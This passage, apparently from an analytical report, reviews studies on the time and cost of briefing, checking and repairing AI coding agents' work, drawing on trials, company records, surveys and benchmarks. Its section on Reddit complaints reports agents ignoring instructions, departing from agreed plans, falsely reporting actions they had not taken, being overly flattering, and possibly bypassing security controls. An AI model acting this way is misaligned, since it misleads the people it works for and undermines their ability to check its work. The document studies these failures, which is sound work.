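These trials are good at measuring how AI changes the time people spend on chosen tasks, but less informative about what happens afterwards. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI scored 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without, and finished only marginally faster, according to PPC Land. Developers who asked the AI for explanations instead of handing it the work didn't show this drop in understanding.

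In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a small web game and then add features to it. They randomly gave some students an agent that edited their code and the others a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users built a more accurate first version in less time but understood their code much less well. When everyone added features with only the chatbot, the agent users did little better than the others, and they did worse after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. Students who pasted in the instructions or accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code least.

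The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is well over a year old. A stronger model would probably build a better first version, but the student still wouldn't have written it. A supervisor who saves time by delegating one task can therefore find the next one harder to check or repair.

AI-assisted code doesn't seem to be harder for other people to work on. Borg and colleagues (2025) had developers add a feature to a web application with or without AI, then randomly gave the results to new developers to extend without AI. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professionals. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the median time to add the first feature was 30.7% lower with AI. The new developers took about the same time and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the code they started from was written with AI. AI could still weaken its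 users' understanding, because the new developers hadn't written the original code in either case.

Measurements can also leave out other people's time. METR counted the time its developers spent responding to reviewers but not the time the reviewers spent. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that reviews took longer after companies adopted agents.

Doing each task faster may not lead to more finished work, at least for a while. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers gave two months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents. Over the next six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than a control group but finished no more papers for journals or online posting. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, and many people in the control group used AI anyway.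 For example, 25% of the control group used it for data cleaning, compared with 34% of those given Claude Code. Social scientists who had already chosen to use agents produced more research than those who hadn't, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

Trials like METR's also miss work that people wouldn't have attempted without AI, because developers list their tasks in advance. When METR analysed seven staff members' records of using Claude Code in January 2026, it estimated that their tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. But in a sample of eight pull requests from one person, the equivalent of three and a half were work the person would otherwise have skipped, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If an agent takes an hour to build a handy but inessential tool that would have taken its supervisor two days, it hasn't saved her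 two days, because she wouldn't have built the tool herself.

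## Workplace records and developer surveys

Trials like METR's follow selected tasks only while someone is working on them. Workplace records cover everything a company's developers submit over months or years, including what happens when colleagues review it. But AI use at work isn't randomly assigned, so researchers have to find another basis for comparison.

### A company that set out to double its output

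In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. The higher figure works out to about $19 per pull request,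 which would buy 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $75 an hour.

Some of the increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then took out the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%, while those coworkers' output rises by 10%. The estimated effect of AI is a rise of about 18% (1.30/1.10 ≈ 1.18). This comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as holidays or pressure from the new target.

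By this method, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and the increase grew with use, reaching 46% by April 2026. This estimate depends on the assumption that, without AI, the adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues' output. Adopters' output was flat relative to their colleagues' before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. But a developer might start using AI in the same month as a burst of work on a new product, and the estimate would include the extra output from that burst. Developers who submit more code also accumulate more AI use, so some of the later growth may occur because more productive developers use AI more.

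The comparison group wasn't entirely free of AI either. Of the 113 developers whose tool records showed no AI use, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as written by AI. The estimated average effect of adopting AI ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lowest estimates could be due to chance.

The company was also an unusually good place to use AI, with unlimited tool budgets and a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones the increase was only 12% and could be chance. That fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on projects about ten years old.

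### Cheaper checking or less checking

Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers. The table illustrates a rise from 100 pull requests to 310, using the shares that He and colleagues report.

| Pull requests with | Share before | Share after | Of 100 before | Of 310 after |
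|---|---|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| A written human comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests in total, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

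This had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. After merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

Checking may have become easier. If an AI reviewer catches the routine mistakes, a person has less to comment on and can approve the change after a shorter look. Alternatively, people may have checked less and let more errors through. That would also look like a success at first, just as the engineer's imperfect check in the earlier example saved her time until the errors came to light.

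Careful human review doesn't appear to have become faster. Among merged pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit (a saved set of changes) to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. The same figure for all pull requests fell in 2026 because more of them skipped careful human review. AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

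These figures include waiting time as well as work, so a reviewer who needed five minutes for each change could still have a long queue. But together with the growing number of changes that nobody reviewed, they make it likely that the company saved human time mostly by checking less. It is much less clear whether the AI reviewers made up for this.

Reverts are a weak test of that, because someone has to notice a fault before they can undo it. A company that looks less closely may find fewer faults, and some faults take months to cause trouble. The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it wouldn't reveal a slow build-up of escaped errors or of code that is hard to maintain. A better test would be a blind audit like the one Lijo proposes, in which engineers inspect a random sample of merged changes from before and after. The earlier standard wasn't especially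 high, since about half of all pull requests already got a human approval without a comment.

### Open-source projects after Copilot's preview

Concern about AI using up experts' time began with much weaker tools. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's open-source projects in the year before and the year after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. It compares projects in the five programming languages the preview officially supported, including Python and JavaScript, with projects in other languages, such as Java and C.

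Relative to the comparison group, core developers (the quarter who had made the most commits) made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Projects in the supported languages also needed 2.4% more follow-up changes to get pull requests accepted, after allowing for how many there were. Xu and colleagues conclude that less experienced people used AI to submit more code, and that reviewing it took experts away from their own programming.

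The numbers don't fit this explanation very well. By the paper's estimate, each core developer at Microsoft did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. Reviews could have displaced that many commits only if each review took as long as about 16 commits. The increase in reviews was also only weakly significant.

Some of the pattern may be regression to the mean. People who were unusually active one year tend to be less active the next, and unusually inactive people tend to become more active. The comparison with other languages may not remove this effect. Xu and colleagues also couldn't see who used Copilot. Access to the preview was mostly limited to staff at Microsoft and GitHub and maintainers of popular projects, so some of the less active contributors may not have had it.

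The newer company records show no similar drop in experts' own output. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 42% for senior engineers, 39% for the more senior "staff" engineers, and 27% for engineers below both levels. The differences between levels could be due to chance. Reviewing still took up more of the company's capacity, but experts could also write more code with AI.

### From writing code to releasing software

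Doubling the number of pull requests doesn't necessarily double the amount of useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But developers using AI worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan.

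The economists explain this by weak links. Releasing software requires human work as well as AI work, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two can't replace each other at all. If A is AI's contribution, H is the human contribution and both start at 1 with equal importance, the standard formula for output at that elasticity is

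(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising A to 2.8 while H stays at 1 increases output by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would increase it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but they show how a large increase in coding could produce a modest increase in finished software.

Besides checking, people have to decide what to build, agree on how the parts fit together and find users. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in total use, and better checking wouldn't help an app that nobody wants. The gap between 180% and 30% may also exaggerate the loss, because agents may save their work more often than people do and each release may contain more than before.

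Developers discard much of the code that agents write before a colleague sees it. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites SWE-chat, a Stanford collection of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which only 44% of the agents' code survived into users' commits. Users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back on the agent in 44% of their turns. A user loses little time on a bad draft if she sees at once that it is wrong, but much more if she gives up on it only after several corrections.

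### When someone else has to check

The break-even rule assumes that the person who saves time by delegating also does the briefing and checking. With a pull request, the author gets most of the saving while a reviewer does some of the checking. If both work for the same company, the company at least has a reason to care about the total time spent. Scientific American reports that engineers sometimes help co-workers who have used AI to create incomplete software. Such a co-worker may sincerely report having saved a day, because someone else spent the time repairing the software.

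The incentives are worse when the sender is a stranger. In 2019, curl, a widely used free program for transferring data over the internet, started paying for reports of security flaws. Its founder, Stenberg (2026), announced the end of the programme that January in *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026*. He told the Swedish electronics site etn.se, in *cURL removes bug bounties*, that bad reports, including AI "slop", had been increasing and that the project had to reduce the number of reports "in order not to drown". The maintainers had to spend a lot of time establishing that most of the AI-generated reports were nonsense.

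People might keep sending such reports because maintainers do the checking, so delegation can benefit the sender even when most reports are false. As an invented example, suppose someone spends five minutes getting an AI system to write each report, and one report in 50 earns a $500 reward. The sender earns $500 for a little over four hours' work. If each false report takes a maintainer an hour to disprove, the project spends 49 hours on the other 49.

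Ending the rewards gives people less reason to send false reports but doesn't make those reports easier to check. The project said in a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that the rewards gave people too strong an incentive to find and make up problems in bad faith. It also threatens to ban and publicly ridicule people who waste its time, which further discourages bad reports.

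These measures may also discourage some useful work. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a collection of posts about the decision, Stenberg knows of over 100 useful AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. A sender who confirms that a flaw is real before reporting it has already done much of the checking. Senders who skip that step cause the trouble, and a maintainer often has to check a report to find out whether its sender did.

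### What developers say about supervising agents

Surveys can capture information missing from a company's records, such as why someone chose not to use an agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 59% said they worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said they did so when guiding and correcting the agent further would take more effort than the task itself. Many developers therefore already apply something like the break-even rule, though they have to guess the numbers.

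Most respondents thought delegation was worthwhile overall. Agents reduced workload for 83% of them and the mental effort of tasks for 72%. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written, followed by keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

These answers can both be true, and half of all respondents gave both. An engineer who replaces an hour of fairly easy programming with 25 minutes of difficult review has less work to do but may find it harder. But the survey measured how demanding respondents found supervision, not how long it took, and METR's developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The 83% figure is therefore better evidence of how people feel about their workload than of how many hours they saved.

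The survey also suggests that developers don't check everything they accept. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. In such cases, developers skimp on checking because they would have to spend a lot of time fixing any problems they found.

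Respondents who reviewed code carefully were only slightly more careful about what agents did while working, such as running commands or opening sensitive files. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, because many actions are routine. But deleting data or exposing a password may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code carefully won't necessarily catch it.

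For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 158 software engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, with 95 answering both times. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code because of AI. Of six tasks, only reviewing took more time on average, and the increase was slight. Among people who answered both surveys, the balance shifted modestly from creating code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it.

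Vella and Blincoe argue that reviewing is only part of the new work, and propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. Their list of six traditional tasks didn't include writing instructions for the AI, so respondents could report spending less time on nearly every task even if they spent much of the saved time on those instructions.

### What users complain about

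Complaints show in more detail what goes wrong during delegation. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents, mostly for programming. They used a language model to identify 4,367 posts containing 6,623 complaints about agents handling a task in ways the user hadn't wanted. They sorted these complaints into 23 types.

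The five most common types made up about 59% of the complaints:

| The agent | Share of complaints |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it hadn't taken | 10.3% |
| Used far more time or money than the task needed | 9.1% |

An agent that keeps running without making progress needs more monitoring, and one that ignores instructions makes careful briefing less useful. If an agent falsely reports that work is finished, the user has to check everything. In one post, a user asked for changes to 15 files and later found that the agent had left one unchanged but reported changing it. Another user said that watching and correcting the agent made the work take several times longer than doing it alone.

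The complaints also changed between January 2025 and June 2026. The share about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about wasted resources or stopping at the wrong time rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions, so people gave them longer tasks with more room for waste. If so, supervisors still had to watch the improved agents, but for different problems.

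These shares are weak evidence of how often each problem occurs, because people post about what annoys or surprises them. The researchers also excluded cases where an agent couldn't do the task, so the figures leave out one of the most basic reasons for repair. To learn more about frequency, they showed 73 experienced users written examples of the problems. How often users had met a problem was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. For instance, 13 of 16 users had experienced agents being too flattering or apologetic, a problem that made up only 1.3% of the complaints.

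Users also thought that the most serious problems were the hardest to notice. They easily notice an agent that irritates them by asking for permission too often, but they may have no reason to check whether it has bypassed a security control. Surveys will tend to miss some of the most serious failures because people can't report problems they never found.

### What records and surveys leave out

In both the records and the surveys, developers spend less of their effort writing code and more directing and checking it, and the checking hasn't kept up. The company's records show a growing number of changes without a human comment, which fits what Wu and colleagues' respondents said about approving code they didn't fully understand.

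Most survey respondents said their workload had fallen, while reviewers at the company had twice as many pull requests to handle. Both can be true, because the survey asked people about their own agents. A developer whose agent saves her an hour can truthfully report a lighter workload, even if her pull request takes up half an hour of a colleague's day. Wu and colleagues also surveyed only current users, so they missed anyone who had given up on agents because of the supervision they required. Surveys also depend on memory. When Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 participants to describe a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying, though the written examples reminded them of many more.

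Company records don't depend on memory, but they contain very little about supervision time. An approval without a comment looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour reading the code or ten seconds. Pull requests also don't show how long the author spent briefing the agent or how many drafts she threw away. If an engineer spends an hour trying to get an agent to fix the login service, gives up and fixes it herself, the only trace may be one ordinary pull request.

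## Tests that measure the price of checking and repair

Researchers can measure directly what it costs for one language model to supervise another. The developer charges for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the supervising model reads or writes, so the bill covers briefing, monitoring, checking and repair. Gu and Lin (2026) used such bills in *Delegent* to test whether handing part of a strong model's work to a much weaker one can save money.

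### A strong model with a weak delegate

The supervisor in most of their tests was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. One delegate, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), needs a workstation to run. The other, MiniCPM5-2B, has 2 billion and fits on a laptop. Sol wrote a brief, and the delegate searched the code or ran tests and sent back a short report. Sol received only the report and was supposed to make the code changes itself.

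Gu and Lin ran three sets of programming tasks with and without the small models. A task counted as solved if the final code passed tests hidden from the models.

| Tasks | Solved: Sol alone / with 27B / with 2B | Sol's cost per task: alone / with 27B / with 2B |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50) | 46 / 46 / 47 | $0.24 / $0.11 / $0.13 |
| SWE-bench Pro (75) | 63 / 63 / 62 | $0.62 / $0.23 / $0.27 |
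| DeepSWE (50) | 29 / 29 / 30 | $2.11 / $0.70 / $0.71 |

Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a loss of several tasks, but the other results make a large loss unlikely. Sol also answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly both with and without the larger delegate, which cut Sol's cost to 41% of the original. The table leaves out the cost of running the delegates. At a commercial provider's prices, the 27B model adds about 10 cents to a DeepSWE task, bringing the total to 38% of the original cost.

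In the "alone" runs, Sol still delegated to copies of itself, which Claude Code allows, on 98% of the DeepSWE tasks. The copies accounted for 53% of the $2.11, so Sol's own share was about 99 cents. That share fell to 70 cents, a saving of roughly 30%. Most of the overall saving came from replacing expensive delegates with cheaper ones.

### Why longer tasks save more

Delegation saved more on tasks that took more calls. On tasks where Sol made fewer than 25 calls without the small models, delegation typically cut the cost to about 60% of that of working alone, but on 11% of these tasks it cost more. On tasks that took more than 200 calls, the cost fell to about a quarter, and delegation never cost more.

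An agent rereads its whole working record at each call, and the record keeps growing. Sol's prices are $10 per million tokens written, $2 per million tokens read for the first time and 10 cents per million reread. Suppose each call adds 1,000 tokens to the record. Over 20 calls, the model rereads 190,000 tokens, which costs about 2 cents. Over 200 calls, it rereads 19.9 million, which costs about $2. Halving the number of calls would save about $1.50 on the long task but only about 1.5 cents on the short one. The saving on the short task would be canceled if Sol wrote just 1,500 tokens of briefs and reasoning about the reports.

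The way Gu and Lin grouped the tasks probably exaggerates the effect. The same agent can take a short or long route through a task by chance, and a long run would both put the task in the "long" group and make delegation look cheap by comparison. But the averages in the table don't have this problem and show a similar pattern. With the larger delegate, Sol's cost fell to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks were shortest, 37% on SWE-bench Pro and 33% on DeepSWE.

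In one version of BrowseComp-Plus, a test made up of search questions, Sol could search files with a command that returned only the matching lines. In another, the search engine returned whole documents, so the same questions took more than twice as much reading. Delegation cut the cost to 63% of what it was without delegation in the first version and 31% in the second. The savings seem to depend more on how much reading a question requires than on how hard it is.

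### Handing over legwork or the whole job

Sol needed instructions on what to delegate. Without them, it solved only 22 DeepSWE tasks with the 2B delegate, compared with 29 alone, and the run still cost 51% as much as the original. With the 27B delegate, it solved 28.

The 2B model is far too weak to write this kind of code. When Gu and Lin had each delegate attempt 30 whole DeepSWE tasks alone, the 27B model solved five and the 2B model solved none. But a model that can't fix a fault may still be able to find the relevant file or report which tests fail. The instruction told Sol to delegate that kind of work, make the code changes itself and confirm any fact that its fix depended on. Given this instruction, Sol solved 30 tasks with the 2B delegate, although the delegate still edited the project's code in 9 of the 50 runs.

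Some of the difference between 22 and 30 could be luck. Sol solved 34 tasks when it followed the same instruction with copies of itself as delegates, and it's unclear whether that reflects better organisation or luck. The instruction certainly saved money, reducing the cost to 60% even with those expensive copies. It also told Sol to stop maintaining a task list, which had used up many calls.

Delegating the whole job would work much worse, as the break-even rule shows. The 27B model succeeds on about a sixth of these tasks, so Sol could expect to save about 35 cents of its $2.11. Briefing and checking would have to cost less than that, and checking a whole solution is much harder than confirming a line number. Delegating the whole job to the 2B model would not save money at any price.

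### Waiting time and a different supervisor

With the 27B delegate, the typical DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25, and the short SWE-bench Verified tasks took about twice as long. Faster hardware would reduce the delay. A person waiting for a DeepSWE result would save $1.41 for about 13 extra minutes, or about $6.50 an hour, so delegation makes more sense for jobs that run unattended.

Gu and Lin also tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the supervisor on DeepSWE. Its cost fell only to 69%, compared with 34% for Sol. Sol repeatedly edits, tests and fixes, and without a small delegate it took 84 turns per task in its main loop. Opus plans first and took 18, so it had much less legwork to delegate. The delegates' 21 turns saved Opus only five of its own.

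Opus also wrote briefs of about 130 words, compared with Sol's 45, and asked most of its questions before it changed any code. It solved 38 tasks on average with a delegate and 34 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Opus often had its delegates check its work, so some of its potential savings may have gone toward improving quality.

### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Passing hidden tests is a lower standard than most software projects use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects in METR's first trial of AI coding tools. The tasks had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 changes that METR's researchers read was ready to merge.

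The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair each change. The four that had passed the tests still needed 26 minutes, compared with about 48 for the rest. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one didn't do everything the task required.

A repair time of 42 minutes leaves 36 of the original 78 for everything else. If briefing takes 10 minutes and checking takes 20, as in the engineer's example, the supervisor saves only 6 minutes, and one wasted prompt could use up that saving. This makes the slowdown in METR's trial easier to understand. But the repair times are rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects and who had the finished human version to compare with. A real supervisor wouldn't have that version, so the repair might take her longer. She could, however, ask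 the agent to write the missing documentation.

METR (2026) later asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed automated tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste. Even allowing for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem.

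The gap greatly affects how long a task an agent seems able to handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but it had an even chance of satisfying the maintainers only on tasks of about 8 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are imprecise. The agents also got only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments.

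The maintainers recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. METR did not report these figures, which would show directly how much of the maintainers' time went to checking.

### FrontierCode and newer models

The newest model in METR's review is more than a year old. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has since built a test that also measures whether a maintainer would merge the code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Programs and a language model then apply the criteria. One check runs the agent's new tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. Another looks for changes to files the agent had no reason to touch.

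Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets, including less important ones such as style.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 led at first with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the earlier version. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. Because an acceptable solution can lose points for style, Fable's share of acceptable solutions must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher, a big improvement on the agent that produced nothing METR would merge.

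The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, an agent may fix a fault in the place the task mentions but leave the same fault in related code. Checking for this kind of mistake takes a lot of work, because the reviewer has to look at code the agent didn't change.

A score of zero gives little indication of how much work a repair would take. In one task from the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all warning messages through a new function. For messages of several lines, it sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, but a later change to the function would not affect the other lines, so the maintainer had made this a blocker. A supervisor who noticed the problem could probably have it fixed in minutes, yet the solution would score the same as one that didn't work at all.

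Franzen reports that Fable averaged $6.72 a task on FrontierCode 2.0 at its "High" setting, which would pay for about five minutes of an engineer at $75 an hour. Opus 5.5 got nearly the same score at its highest setting for $12.82. Fable's highest setting cost $44.70 and scored lower than the setting below it, so paying for more computation doesn't reliably reduce repairs.

### Reviewing and redoing professional work

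OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of jobs. In its calculation, an expert reviews the model's output and redoes the task if the output isn't good enough. With GPT-5, this cuts the average time per task from 404 minutes to about 360, including about 4.5 minutes for the model to run. If the expert instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the average is about 291 minutes.

Patwardhan and colleagues did the same for three older models, and for cost as well as time, which they calculated from median wages and the models' fees. Each ratio in the table is the expert's time or cost working alone divided by the time or cost with the model, so a ratio below 1 means that using the model took longer or cost more.

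| Model | Success rate | Speed: one try / repeated tries | Cost saving: one try / repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 / 0.46 | 0.90 / 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 / 1.06 | 1.06 / 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 / 1.28 | 1.13 / 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 / 1.39 | 1.18 / 1.63 |

Repeated tries work very badly with GPT-4o, because the expert needs eight attempts on average and spends 109 minutes reviewing each one. Newer models should do much better than any of these models. With a single try, a model that succeeded 80% of the time and took as long as GPT-5 would make the expert about twice as fast.

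These ratios count every output that didn't beat a human expert's work as a failure. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs and rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. They considered the rest usable or better than the human version. If the expert had to redo only the bad ones, the total time would fall to about 185 minutes and the speedup would rise from 1.12 to about 2.2. About 3% of the losing outputs were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, and the calculation doesn't include the harm from failing to catch one.

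The review time is also only a rough guide. Graders spent the 109 minutes comparing pieces of work, which may take longer than reading one. But checking a report before signing it could take longer still, because the signer might want to find every mistake, which isn't necessary for deciding which of two reports is better.

GDPval also shows that the models' success rates were highest on tasks that take an expert less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Delegating a long task could save more time but is less likely to do so. Delegent avoided most of this problem because Sol kept the overall task and handed over only small pieces. Newer agents can manage more on their own. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

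When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. An expert who saves time by writing shorter instructions may lose that time redoing more failed tasks.

### Measured costs and human standards

Delegent has the most complete accounts of these tests, but its supervisor is very unlike a person. Sol can reread 100,000 tokens for one cent, while a person would need about five hours to read that much text. An engineer therefore can't use the 67% saving to estimate how much time she would save. The advice to hand over searching and testing but keep the decisions seems more likely to apply to human supervisors, since a person can also confirm a file name faster than she can check a whole fix.

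Delegent's solved tasks might also fail a maintainer's review. Sol was meant to write the code with or without a delegate, so delegation probably didn't raise the failure rate much. But if maintainers rejected half of the solutions, each acceptable one would cost twice as much in either case, not counting the human review.

METR and GDPval used human judges but had to estimate or assume the repair time. GDPval assumes an expert throws away a failed output and starts again, whereas METR's researchers estimated repairs would take about 54% of the original time. If that also held for GDPval's tasks, GPT-5's speedup from a single try would be about 1.6 instead of 1.12. But software repairs may be a poor guide to legal or financial work, and the 54% estimate comes from only 15 changes.

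METR suggests comparing how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished change, including rounds of review. Such a study would also need to record the supervisor's time separately from the agent's running time.

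## Experiments on detecting a delegate's errors

How long a check takes depends on where the errors are and whether they look like errors. Suppose the engineer knows that a junior colleague writes sound code but tends to forget to handle expired passwords. She can read the password code closely and skim the rest, which might take 8 minutes instead of 20. If the same number of errors could be anywhere in the code, skimming would miss most of them.

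### Easy steps after hard ones

When a person gets a hard step right, that is usually good evidence that they got the easier steps right too. It is weaker evidence for an AI system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression of one model, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a broader review, similarly finds that AI has overtaken human experts on many well-specified tasks, while people remain better calibrated and more reliable over long tasks.

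The best-known experiment on uneven ability is *Navigating the jagged technological frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group a first task to measure their ability, then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

Some of the consultants developed and marketed a new product, an 18-part job that suited GPT-4 well. Those with AI finished 12.2% more of the work, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality, according to One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs*, a post by Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers. Others had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes to solve a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Business Data Solutions' summary of the study, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged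 Technological Frontier* (2026), reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

The researchers picked a case that the AI would get wrong, so the drop of about 19 percentage points doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. GPT-4 is also old, and current models may well solve that case. The experiment is more useful as evidence about how well people check an AI's work. Most of these consultants could have solved the case alone, yet many of those with AI didn't notice that it had led them to a wrong answer.

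Supervisors can also draw the wrong conclusion from errors they do notice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier research in which people thought a model less accurate if it failed an easy task than if it failed a hard one. This makes sense for a human delegate, since someone who fails at easy work will probably fail at hard work too. If a system has uneven abilities, a mistake on an easy task is weaker evidence of how it will perform on other tasks.

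In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated AI systems that sometimes failed to spot a person. Their ratings depended on how plausible the misses were as well as on how many there were. A supervisor who judges this way could prefer a delegate that makes many plausible mistakes to one that makes a few implausible ones.

### When the pair does worse than its better half

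Having a person correct an AI's work may give a worse result than letting the better of the two work alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, according to Martech Zone, a marketing site, which is fairly small. A pair can still do better than the person alone when it does worse than the AI alone.

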